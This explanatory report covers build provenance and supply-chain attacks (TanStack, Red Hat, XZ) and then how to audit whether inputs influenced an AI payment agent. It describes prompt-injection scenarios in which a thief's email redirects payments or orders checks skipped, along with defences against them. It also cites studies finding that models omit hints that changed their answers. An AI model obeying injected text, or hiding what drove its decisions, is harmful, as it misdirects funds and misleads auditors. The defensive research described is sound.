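1. A developer changes the source code, and a colleague reviews the change before it enters the project's repository.
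2. A build platform, a service that runs build jobs for many projects, fetches the source and any other packages it needs. It then runs the project's build steps, which produce the package as a single file.
3. The project publishes the file in a registry such as npm, which JavaScript developers use. The registry links the name `account-check` to the newest file.
4. The company's server asks the registry for `account-check`, downloads the file and runs it.

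SLSA has collected examples of attacks at every one of these points. One attacker added malicious changes to PHP's source code. At SolarWinds, an implant on the build platform altered the software during each build. Another attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where Codecov's customers would download it, and another published a package with a name similar to that of a popular package, Browserify.

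Reviewing the source code doesn't protect users if the file they download came from different code. Build provenance addresses this gap with a statement, usually signed, of which platform built the file, from what source and with what settings.

### SLSA's build levels

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Version 1.2 of SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance:

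| Build level | What the writer of the provenance must do | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Generate provenance automatically, though it may be unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance | Changes made after the build |
| 3 | Also keep the signing key away from the build steps, and stop builds from influencing one another | Tampering during the build |

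Forging provenance is trivial at Level 1. At Level 2 it requires a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one, and at Level 3 it requires exploiting a flaw, which most attackers could not do.

The levels depend on a division inside the build platform. The project chooses the build steps, so any code that gets into the project can run during the build. A separate part of the platform, the control plane, starts each build, and the project does not control it. From Level 2 upwards, the control plane has to write the provenance, much as the harness rather than the model should write an agent's log.

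As an exception, the build steps may report the digest of the finished file themselves. A thief could therefore falsely claim that their build produced the official `account-check` file. This does no harm, because the provenance would still name the thief's repository, and anyone who checked the repository would reject the provenance.

### Which fields must be complete

Shortened, the provenance for `account-check` might look like this:

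```
subject:               account-check-2.1.0, digest 5678...
builder.id:            example-builder/hosted
externalParameters:    repository = payments/account-check
                       ref = refs/heads/main
resolvedDependencies:  payments/account-check at commit 7fd1...
                       number-tools-1.4.2, digest 90ab...
```

The builder's identity, `builder.id`, represents everything the reader has to trust for the build to be faithful: the platform's software, its hardware and the people who run it. The `externalParameters` are the settings that someone outside the platform can choose, here the repository and the branch. SLSA treats these as untrusted, so the reader has to check them. The `resolvedDependencies` are the files the build fetched, including the exact version of the source.

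SLSA requires the builder's identity from Level 1 upwards, but its rules on completeness differ for the other two fields:

| Field | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `externalParameters` | Best effort | Should be complete, but may have gaps | Must be complete |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Best effort | Best effort | Best effort |

Even at the highest level, the provenance may omit something that went into the package. In SLSA's example, a build runs a script from the web, and the script downloads an archive. The provenance should list both, but it can reach Level 3 without listing either. It also doesn't directly record what the build exchanged with the platform's cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. The reader is supposed to trust that the builder kept the cache clean.

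A package's level also covers only its own build. `account-check` could have Level 3 provenance even if `number-tools`, which it contains, has none. SLSA made the levels independent because otherwise no project could reach Level 3 until everything it used had done so, including its compiler, the compiler used to build that compiler, and so on.

### Why the reader needs expectations

Suppose a thief copies the source of `account-check` into a new repository, adds a line that replaces certain account numbers, and builds the result on the same hosted platform. The platform generates and signs accurate Level 3 provenance. The thief then uses a maintainer's stolen password to publish the file as the new version of `account-check`.

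The signature is valid and every field is true. The company can detect the fraud only by comparing the fields with values it already had:

| Field | Expected | Thief's package |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | `example-builder/hosted` | `example-builder/hosted` |
| Repository | `payments/account-check` | `thief/account-check` |
| Branch | `refs/heads/main` | `refs/heads/main` |

If the company took the correct repository from the provenance itself, the thief would be choosing the standard for judging the thief's own package.

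For the full check, the company keeps a list of builders it trusts, with the highest SLSA level it trusts each one to reach. It verifies that one of them signed the provenance and that the digest in the provenance matches the file. It then compares the repository and other parameters with the expected values. SLSA advises rejecting any parameter that the checking program doesn't recognise, because an attacker might use an unfamiliar setting to change what the build does.

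Expectations about a package's provenance can come from several places. The project can publish them, but an attacker may try to change them along with the package, so SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve any change. In the Go programming language, a package's name is the location of its repository, so the name fixes the expected source. A company with no better information can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert if later provenance differs, but this works only if the first version was trustworthy.

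Without such a check, an attestation protects nobody at installation. As SLSA puts it, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". Inspecting only the signature is little better. *Verified Builds*, a guide for developers, warns that such a policy accepts anything signed by anyone. An investigator can still use an unchecked attestation afterwards to find out which source and platform produced a bad file.

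### How in-toto separates the work from the right to do it

SLSA provenance describes one build, but the reader must check separately whether that build was the right one. In-toto, an open framework for recording supply chains, lets a project's owner specify the expected process in a signed document called a layout. The layout lists the steps, the people or machines allowed to carry out each one, and how the output of one step must match the input of the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a separate record, called a link, containing digests of the step's inputs and outputs.

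For `account-check`, with short numbers in place of real digests, the documents might contain this:

```
layout, signed by the project owner
  write:  Ana may do this
  build:  Builder may do this, using the source from "write"

link, signed by Ana
  write:  produced source 42

link, signed by Builder
  build:  used source 42, produced package 92
```

A user with the owner's public key first verifies the layout. The user then checks that each step has a link from someone the layout allows, that the source digests match, and that the downloaded file has digest 92. If somebody altered the source on its way to the builder, the source digest in the builder's link would differ from the one in Ana's.

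Suppose Ana builds the package on her laptop and signs an accurate link for the build. Her signature is valid, but the check fails because the layout assigns that step to the builder. A record of what happened could not have revealed this problem by itself. The invoice record has the same limitation. Its eight lines resemble links, but it has no layout defining who may order a payment.

SLSA recommends in-toto's format for attestations and specifies what information they need at each level. An in-toto layout is only as reliable as the owner's control of their key, because anyone who steals it can sign a new layout that authorizes them to do every step.

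### Sigstore's short-lived identities

Signing every release is awkward if developers have to guard a private key for years. They lose keys, and a stolen key lets the thief sign until someone notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with an identity that lasts for minutes. For an automated release job, it works like this:

1. The service that runs the job, such as GitHub, gives it a token stating which repository and workflow it belongs to. A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated job. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to other services.
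2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with the token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the attestation and throws the private key away.
5. Sigstore's public append-only log, Rekor, receives an entry for the signature. Readers can use the recorded time to confirm that the certificate was still valid when the job signed.

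The certificate identifies the workflow whose job signed the file, which a reader can check against what they expected more easily than an unfamiliar key. A project can also search the log for signatures made in its name that it doesn't recognise. But the certificate doesn't identify which code within the job requested the signature, so malicious code that gets into a release job can sign as the project.

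### Valid provenance on malicious packages

This happened to TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a security advisory. They carried valid provenance. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), TanStack's own account, reconstructs the attack:

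1. The attacker copied TanStack's repository, added malicious code and proposed the result as a change to the original.
2. TanStack had an automated job that measured how proposed changes affected the size of its packages. It ran without a maintainer's approval and built the outsider's code with access to the main repository's cache.
3. The malicious code saved a poisoned collection of packages in the cache, under the name that the release job would later look up. The attacker then replaced the proposal with an empty one and closed it.
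4. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless change. This started the release job, which loaded the poisoned cache and ran the malicious code in it.
5. The job's tests failed, so it skipped its publishing step. But the malicious code had found the job's OIDC token in the machine's memory, and it used the token to publish directly to npm.

A second release job published another malicious version of each package a few minutes later. Installing one ran a program that stole passwords and keys, then looked for other packages the victim maintained and infected them. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The organisations it reached included Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, which later published a review of the resulting ransom incident.

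The attacker used the project's real release job, so the provenance named the expected builder, repository and workflow. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) acknowledges that a check on the builder would have passed. The comparison that exposes the thief's copy of `account-check` would not have detected this attack.

Relying on a record requires six premises, and the one that failed most clearly here was that no entry is missing. The poisoned cache changed what the build produced, but SLSA's format doesn't require an entry for it. Leaving it out is safe only if the platform stops one build from tampering with another's cache, and this platform didn't. The premise that the entries are genuine was also doubtful. The attestations appeared to come from TanStack's release process, but malicious code had obtained the signatures, and the real publishing step never ran.

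Kurmi (2026), writing for the security firm that detected the attack, reported that the packages had valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA corrected this, explaining that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack, because Level 3 forbids both the cache poisoning and the access to signing credentials that the attacker relied on.

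The conclusion is right but partly true by definition, since a platform that allows cache poisoning does not meet Level 3. In practice, readers can't infer the level from a valid signature. They have to know what the builder behind it guarantees, and in this case even a specialist firm got that wrong.

Level 3 doesn't protect against a dishonest administrator of the build platform. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow. The draft *Build Env Track Basics* describes a planned SLSA track for build environments, which still assumes full trust in the software installed in them.

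Both release jobs ended in failure, yet packages appeared while they were running. Standard checking tools ignore this mismatch, which could have revealed the attack. SLSA estimates that an alert for it would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers. Linsley considers the failed tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have kept them passing and gone unnoticed for hours longer.

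### When the source itself is bad

In the next wave of attacks, an attacker who had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account pushed malicious changes to several of the company's repositories on 1 June 2026, without code review. Red Hat's own build jobs then published at least 32 packages with valid SLSA provenance, according to Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks. The build worked correctly, and the packages came from the source and pipeline named in their provenance. The premise about authority failed because the attacker had no right to change the code.

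A stricter check might have stopped the attack. The malicious changes were orphan commits, meaning they weren't connected to the project's main history. SLSA suggests checking that the source version belongs to an expected branch, and an orphan commit would fail that check. SLSA 1.2 also has a separate track for source code, with attestations of who made a change and whether it passed the required review. A user who required those attestations as well as build provenance would have had another reason to reject the packages.

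Review doesn't help if the attacker has a legitimate role in the project. The best-known case is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for over two years and became a maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with hidden code that could give an attacker control of a machine through its remote login service. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor in March after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual.

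Build provenance might have made the XZ attack harder. Part of the malicious code was in the published archives but not in the public repository, so an archive built automatically from the repository would have left it out. But Jia Tan could have committed that part too, and an in-toto layout would probably have authorized Jia Tan to make releases. SLSA does not claim to stop trusted people who collude, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them.

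### Building the package twice

Another defence is to have an independent party build the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give an identical file, the two results should have the same digest. The second builder provides an independent check on the package, as a second writer does for an agent's log.

A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have included the poisoned cache, so its files would have differed from the published ones, but rebuilding the Red Hat packages from the attacker's commits would have reproduced the malware exactly. Comparing rebuilds also fails if both builders run the same vulnerable software, because an attacker could then compromise both. SLSA notes that some builds are hard to make reproducible.

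### Signed models, tools and agent code

A company could ask for attestations of every part of its payment agent. SLSA's definition of an artifact covers any fixed piece of data, so a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can have provenance too. A developer typically signs a model by hashing each file, listing the digests and signing the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that the files are the ones the developer released.

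A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

One could also treat training as a build. The training program and its settings would be external parameters, and the datasets would be dependencies. SLSA's rules would then allow Level 3 provenance to leave out a dataset, even one that an attacker had tampered with. Retraining a large model to check the provenance would rarely be practical, since it is very expensive and seldom produces identical weights.

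An agent also has instructions, a list of tools and a running process. Attestations can cover these as well, but they leave something open each time:

| Part of the agent | What an attestation can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The files match the ones the developer signed | How the model responds to a particular email |
| Harness and tools | A trusted platform built them from the expected source | Whether that source is sound, and what the tools return |
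| Instructions and tool list | They match the version the company approved | What other text reaches the model during a run |
| Running process | The approved program is at the other end of the connection | What it will do next |

Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload identity certificates, which cloud systems issue to running programs, authenticate the container a program runs in but not the content that passes through it. They also observe that someone can manipulate an agent's instructions, steal its credentials or misuse its tools without changing the model.

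Expectation checking also works for the parts of an agent that stay the same between runs. The company can decide beforehand which model, harness, instructions and tools the payment agent should have, and refuse to start it if any digest differs. It can't do this for the emails the agent will read. SLSA addresses a milder version of this problem in builds, where the external parameters may contain a list of commands that changes every time, so nobody can say what the list ought to be. SLSA solves this by moving the commands into a file in the repository, so that a reader of the attestation only has to check the repository. This solution doesn't work for a supplier's email, because the company can't put it in the repository in advance.

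Checking a result by repeating it doesn't carry over well from software to models either. As Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so even knowing for certain which agent is running doesn't settle how it will behave. If an auditor reran the payment agent with the same invoice and it refused to pay, this would not show that anyone had tampered with the original run.

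Signed models and build provenance, like hardware attestation, can't show that a thief's email misled the agent, but they would help the company rule out a tampered harness or a substituted model. If `account-check` later turned out to be malicious, the company could also find every payment that went through the bad version, provided the record of each run included the digest of the software used.

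## Whether a recorded input influenced the decision

A company that records the software used in each run can list every payment that went through a malicious package, but the list won't show which payments the package changed. Likewise, the usage lines in the invoice record show that the agent had the request, the register and the email, but not which of them affected its decision.

An input was available if it was present when the agent made the decision. It influenced the decision if the decision would have been different without it. It supports the decision if its content gives good reason for it. Every combination of the three can occur:

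| Available | Influenced | Supports | Example: the agent pays the new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The supplier's notice, if the change is already in force |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same notice, if the change takes effect in January and the agent pays in November |
| Yes | No | Yes | The register entry confirming the sender, if the agent relied on the mail server's stamp instead |
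| Yes | No | No | A newsletter that turned up in the same inbox search |
| No | Yes | Yes | Last month's letter about the change, if the agent now has only a note it made from the letter |
| No | Yes | No | A letter from another supplier with a similar name, which the agent misfiled in its notes |
| No | No | Yes | The bookkeeper's confirmation, if the agent never opened it |
| No | No | No | Everything else in the mailbox that the agent never opened |

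A document that an agent didn't have when it made a decision can influence that decision only through something the agent did have, such as a note. The document can support the decision without any such link, because support depends only on the document's content. Wang and colleagues point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. To find the cause of a bad payment, an investigator therefore needs to know what influenced the decision, but whether the payment was justified depends on what supported it.

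The definition of influence can give a misleading result when inputs duplicate each other. If two emails give the same new account number, removing either one would not change the payment, so neither influenced it by itself. Removing both would have changed the payment, but a test that removes one input at a time would not detect this.

### What a usage edge establishes

W3C defines usage as "the beginning of utilizing an entity by an activity". Before that moment, the entity could not have affected the activity. A usage edge with a time can therefore rule out an input. If the harness added an email to the prompt only after the model had sent the payment call, that email did not influence the call. The eight-line invoice record can't rule out any input, because its times are blank and its one activity covers the whole run.

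Derivation is a stronger relation because the thing used must have affected the thing generated in some way. W3C's definition includes "a transformation of an entity into another", as well as updating something or building a new thing from an old one. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. The register entry in the third row of the table is like that paint. The record has a `used` line for the register and a `wasGeneratedBy` line for the payment, and both lines would be the same if the entry had been decisive.

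### Where lineage is exact

Database researchers can work out exactly which rows a query result depends on. Suppose the company keeps its suppliers' contacts in one table and their notices about bank accounts in another:

```
contacts                         notices
    supplier       contact           contact  account
c1  Norfolk Paper  Ines          n1  Ines     771
c2  Norfolk Paper  Tom           n2  Tom      771
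                                 n3  Tom      305
```

This query lists each account that a registered contact has given for a supplier:

```
SELECT DISTINCT c.supplier, n.account
FROM contacts c, notices n
WHERE c.contact = n.contact
```

It returns two rows, one for account 771 and one for account 305. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, distinguish three kinds of provenance for such a result. For the row with account 771, they are:

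| Kind | What it identifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why-provenance | Sets of rows that are enough to produce the result | {c1, n1} and {c2, n2} |
| How-provenance | How the query combined those rows | c1·n1 + c2·n2 |
| Where-provenance | The cells from which the query copied a value, here 771 | The account cells of n1 and n2 |

The expression in the middle row is a provenance polynomial, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) introduced in *Provenance Semirings*. Multiplication means that the query needed both rows together, and addition means that either combination would do. A variable set to 0 stands for an absent row. If Tom leaves the supplier and the company deletes his row, c2, we can calculate the effect without running the query again:

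```
account 771:  c1·n1 + c2·n2  becomes  c1·n1 + 0·n2 = c1·n1
account 305:  c2·n3          becomes  0·n3 = 0
```

Account 771 stays in the result because Ines also reported it, while account 305 disappears. The polynomial also handles the duplicate emails correctly, since it shows that either notice of account 771 is enough to keep the account in the result.

A plain list of contributing rows would not show how they combined to produce a result. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results have the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs, so the list for both would be r and s. If someone deletes r as untrustworthy, the first result disappears but the second remains, with the polynomial 2s².

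Even in databases, the method has limits. Rewriting a query can change its where-provenance even when the results stay the same. If our query also returned the contact's name, which is in both tables, the name's source would depend on which table the programmer chose. Plain polynomials also don't capture totals and other aggregates, according to *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025). *Data Flow Control* (2026), which applies database provenance to the data policies of AI agents, notes that there is no agreed version for queries that subtract one set of rows from another. For example, if a query finds accounts that nobody has withdrawn, deleting a withdrawal makes an account appear in the result, but setting a variable to 0 in a polynomial of sums and products can only make results disappear.

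### Why a language model has no such algebra

The polynomial works because each database operation has a fixed meaning. The query matched rows by contact, so we know that n3 played no part in the row for account 771. A language model has no matching rule that excludes part of its prompt. It can use all the preceding text to calculate each word, and how it combines that text depends on billions of numbers that no one can read as a query.

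Here, a sound record is one that never leaves out a real dependence. To be sure of that, the writer of an agent's record has to mark each output as dependent on everything in the prompt. Every action after the agent reads a web page then counts as dependent on that page for the rest of the session, because the harness adds each output to the next prompt. With 40 documents in the prompt and ten later actions, the record would have 400 dependence edges whether the agent had relied on one document or all of them.

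More detailed logging doesn't help, so Wang and colleagues advise anyone building an auditable agent to log at the level of steps and spend the money on making runs replayable and on people or models to judge support.

### What PROV-AGENT's influence query returns

PROV-AGENT, the adaptation of W3C's vocabulary that Souza and colleagues tried on software for a metal 3D printer, illustrates the difference. One of their example queries is meant to find how an agent's decision influenced later activities. A program starts from the decision and follows `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` edges until it reaches the decision for the last layer.

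At each layer, the agent's tool uses the scores for the possible settings, the results of a physics model and the decision for the previous layer, so every decision is connected to all the later ones. In a print of 1,000 layers, the query for layer 2 would return the decisions for the 998 layers above it, and the query for layer 500 would return those for the 500 above it. Anyone who knows the layer number could give the same answer without the graph.

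The answer still helps an engineer who finds a bad decision at layer 500, because it identifies which later decisions might need checking and how the error could have reached them. But the graph would be identical if the agent had ignored every previous decision and picked the highest score each time. To find out whether the decision at layer 500 changed the one at layer 501, the engineer would have to change the first and run the second again.

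The graph may also omit a path by which one decision influences a later one. If an earlier decision gives a working printer a bad setting, the setting alters the metal, and the sensors then measure the altered part. In the lineage that Souza and colleagues describe, sensor data is traced back to the sensor software and the setup of the experiment, not to earlier decisions. An engineer who removed the previous decision from the prompt and asked the model again would miss this physical influence.

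### What citations and stated reasoning leave out

Asking the agent which inputs mattered takes less work than any experiment, but the answers are unreliable. Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether the sources a language model cites support its statements. When they asked seven models 800 medical questions, the cited sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of each model's answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. Newer models may do better, but a reader still has to open the cited source to check whether it supports a statement.

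Stated reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note indicating the answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the test used exam questions rather than payments, so the percentages don't carry over to a current agent. The results do show that an input's absence from the stated reasoning is weak evidence that it had no effect.

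### Removing an input and replaying

Chen and colleagues could detect the hint's influence because they had also asked each question without it. An auditor can do the same with the invoice, given the full prompt from just before the payment call. The auditor removes one input, sends the prompt to the same model and sees what it proposes, with the payment tool disconnected so that no money moves. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor repeats each version, perhaps ten times. The results might look like this:

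| Prompt | Proposed the new account | Proposed the old account |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 0 |
| Without the email | 0 | 10 |
| Without the register entry | 10 | 0 |

The email influenced the payment and the register entry did not, although the usage lines for the two are alike.

Real results are often less clear. If the agent proposed the new account nine times with the email and seven times without it, the email probably made that choice more likely, but nobody could say whether it changed this particular payment. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define a measure for such cases, the control effect:

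control effect = log p − log p₀

Let p be the probability that the agent makes a certain tool call, and p₀ the probability that it does so when outside text can supply facts but can't steer the agent. If p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.01, the control effect, ln(p/p₀), is about 4.5. If p₀ is 0.8, it is only about 0.12. Providers of commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so one has to estimate them from repeated runs or use a rougher test.

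The result of a replay also depends on what replaces the missing input. An agent may stop when a register entry is blank, but ignore a neutral message saying that the search found nothing. The auditor may also be unable to replay the decision because the provider has withdrawn the model. In a study by He and colleagues, runs occasionally differed even with settings meant to remove randomness. They attributed this mainly to providers sending requests to different versions of a model or its servers.

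Duplicate inputs are harder to test because the auditor has to remove them together. If two emails contain the same information, removing only one may not change the decision. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size. An auditor can reduce the work by grouping inputs that contain the same account number, but this won't catch duplicates that make the same point in different words.

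### AttriGuard's test during the run

AttriGuard uses replay to stop prompt injection while the agent is working. He and colleagues start from the idea that the user's request should be the main reason for a tool call, with outside text supplying facts. If the call disappears when the outside text loses its power to give orders, an attacker may be behind it. Each step works like this:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
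2. Another language model rewrites the text that tools have returned, keeping the facts but weakening any commands. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and an order to "you" into a report that the text contains such an order.
3. The agent chooses again, with the same past actions but the rewritten text. Keeping the past actions fixed stops the two runs from drifting apart for harmless reasons.
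4. If the second choice includes an equivalent call, AttriGuard carries out the original one. If not, it blocks the call and warns the agent.

Two calls are equivalent if they use the same tool with the same arguments, or if a judging model accepts the differences as consistent with the user's task.

He and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, with 882 combinations of a task and an attack. None of four standard types of attack succeeded against AttriGuard with any of the four models tested. They then let an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B. Rival defences in the same test failed in 25 to 82 per cent of cases. AttriGuard was weaker with less rewriting, and 12 per cent of one type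 of attack succeeded when only the structured data was turned into sentences.

A call that passes AttriGuard's test may still depend heavily on outside text. Suppose a thief writes in an email, "Our account number is now 771." The rewritten version would say that, according to the email, the account number is 771. Because the thief stated the number as a fact rather than giving an order, the agent would probably propose the same payment with either version, and AttriGuard would allow it. The AttriGuard paper excludes cases in which the user has let outside text fully determine the detail that the attacker wants to control. An auditor can therefore treat a blocked call as evidence that commands in outside text influenced it, but can't conclude from a permitted call that outside text had no influence.

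### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever a program computes from that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that integrity labels are usually trusted and untrusted, and that similar labels mark data as public or secret. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted.

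Applied directly to an agent, this scheme soon marks everything as untrusted, because one outside email in the prompt affects the label of every later output. Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the prompt of the model that plans the work. That model handles the name of a stored item without seeing its contents. For the invoice, its plan might be:

```
account = read_account(email)     untrusted
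amount  = amount_in(request)      trusted
pay(account, amount)
```

A separate model with no access to tools reads the email and fills in the account number. A thief who wrote the email could change the number, but could not add a second payment or make the agent forward the company's files. The plan also restores some of the precision of a database query, because it shows that the account number depends on the email and that the amount and the choice of tool do not. Only the step that reads the email is still opaque.

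The labels are better at ruling influence out than at establishing it. If the tracking covers every route into a value and every route is trusted, no untrusted text influenced that value. An untrusted label shows only that influence was possible, since the email might have repeated an account number that the company would have used anyway. Replay is better at establishing influence. One clear change in the result is enough, but no change may only mean that the auditor didn't remove the right combination of inputs. A company can also base a rule on the label, such as refusing to pay an account number from an untrusted source, though whether the source had the right to supply that number is a separate question.

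A planner that can't read outside text has trouble when the next step depends on what the text contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. He and colleagues found a large one for CaMeL. These are their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | No defence | AttriGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when nobody attacks | 57.6% | 67.4% | 38.0% |
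| Attacks that succeeded, average of four types | 16.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Time per task, under one type of attack | 11 s | 32 s | 165 s |
| Input text per task, same attack, in tokens | 11,924 | 12,804 | 126,572 |

AttriGuard's small increase in tokens (words or parts of words) understates the added computation, because the undefended agent spent many tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions and the count leaves out the models that do the rewriting and judging. With Llama, AttriGuard roughly doubled the input. The Llama agent also completed slightly fewer tasks with AttriGuard than without a defence, so the higher completion rate with Gemini is not a general benefit. The figures for CaMeL come from the developers of a competing defence, who tested CaMeL with its recommended settings.

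### Tracing influence after the run

Neither system is much help to an auditor who has only the trace of an ordinary agent. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which looks for influence in a finished trace. The user lists the tools that bring in outside text, called sources, and the tools that can do harm, called sinks. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint first looks for content from a source in the arguments of the call, using four checks:

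- It adds a unique code to the source text when the agent first reads it, then looks for that code.
- It measures how much of the wording the two texts share.
- It compares their meanings, using a model that turns text into lists of numbers.
- It repeats the comparison of meanings on short pieces of the source, so that one planted sentence doesn't get lost in a long page.

If all four fail, NeuroTaint looks for influence that left no content behind, such as an email that made the agent choose a different tool. It gives a language model two versions of the run, one with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. The model predicts the answer without rerunning the agent. Cai and colleagues also give an example in which NeuroTaint queries the agent again, which would be stronger evidence.

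NeuroTaint also saves its labels along with anything the agent stores in memory. If an agent saves a note on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, the label still connects the report to Monday's source. This covers the cases in the first table where an absent document influenced the decision.

The researchers built a test of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, half of them with a flow from source to sink:

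| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |

In the 40 scenarios that needed the question about neutral text, NeuroTaint found 37 flows. The analysis averaged 0.25 seconds per recorded unit of a run, and each of those questions used about 457 tokens.

The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because its purpose is to enforce rules during a run. As a detector, it treated a path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow, so it often raised an alarm when an agent had read a web page and then written an unrelated report. This is the same mistake as inferring influence from PROV's usage edges. Of its 92 misses, 40 came from four frameworks in which it flagged nothing, which may reflect a problem with connecting it to those frameworks rather than with its method.

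NeuroTaint's own score also needs careful interpretation, because when one of the first four checks succeeds, NeuroTaint reports a flow and does not test whether the agent would have acted differently without that input. If the new account number were in both the register and the email, NeuroTaint could trace it to the email even though the agent had taken it from the register. Most of its false alarms were similar cases, in which the output resembled the source or the model could already have had the information.

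The correct answers in the test also came from the design of each scenario, not from replaying the runs. A scenario designed to contain a flow counted as containing one even if the agent refused to comply. When Cai and colleagues replaced the small model running the agent with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of designed flows that NeuroTaint found fell to 55 per cent, partly because the stronger model had blocked some attacks itself. This way of counting probably explains much of the drop.

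Half of the test scenarios contained a flow, but the share may be far lower in ordinary office work. If 10 of 1,000 source-and-sink pairs had a real flow, NeuroTaint's rates would give about 9 correct alarms and 79 false ones. An auditor could replay those 88 cases, removing the flagged source each time, instead of all 1,000.

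## Whether the instruction or source had authority

A replay can show that the email influenced the invoice payment, but the auditor still has to find out whether the company allows the sender to influence such payments.

Authority over an action is the right to order or permit it. The clerk has this right for payments of up to 5,000 euros, but can't decide where the supplier banks. Authority on a fact belongs to the source that an organisation has designated to settle that fact. Under this company's rules, a notice from the contact in the supplier register settles where the supplier banks, though the contact can't order a payment.

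A thief who writes from the supplier's mailbox has no authority to state facts for the supplier or to give the company orders, yet the line `used(ex:pay, ex:email, -)` is still true. A sender can also claim both kinds of authority in one email. If the real contact sent it, the company should accept the statement of fact "Our account number is now 771" but still ignore the order "Pay today and skip the usual checks."

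### What a delegation line leaves out

The line `actedOnBehalfOf(ex:payagent, ex:clerk)` means that the agent acted as the clerk's delegate. The harness took the clerk's name from a login, so the line is not evidence that the clerk agreed to this or that the company allows it. The line also gives no spending limit or expiry date. PROV allows an added attribute such as `ex:limit="5000 EUR"`, but if the harness wrote it, the limit would be unproved too.

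*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, separates three questions about an agent's action: whether it was permitted, what the agent did, and why the agent believed it should act. The answers are independent. For example, an agent may make a permitted payment because of tool output the system had marked as untrustworthy. The draft links a record of the action to a separate proof of permission, but Rampalli warns that a link shows only that the record's producer claims to have permission. A reader has to open the proof and check that it covers the same action.

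*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends keeping two graphs. A delegation graph shows who holds authority and who gave it to them, and a provenance graph shows where the content came from. A program should check both whenever the agent calls a tool. An inbox appears in both graphs because the agent needs permission to read it and because its messages may contain an attacker's instructions. The invoice record mixes the two graphs, with usage lines about content and a last line about delegation. No line connects the email to a right to change the account.

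### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the system's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it.

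Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation and r is the resource it acts on. Priv(p) is the set of privileges that party p has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
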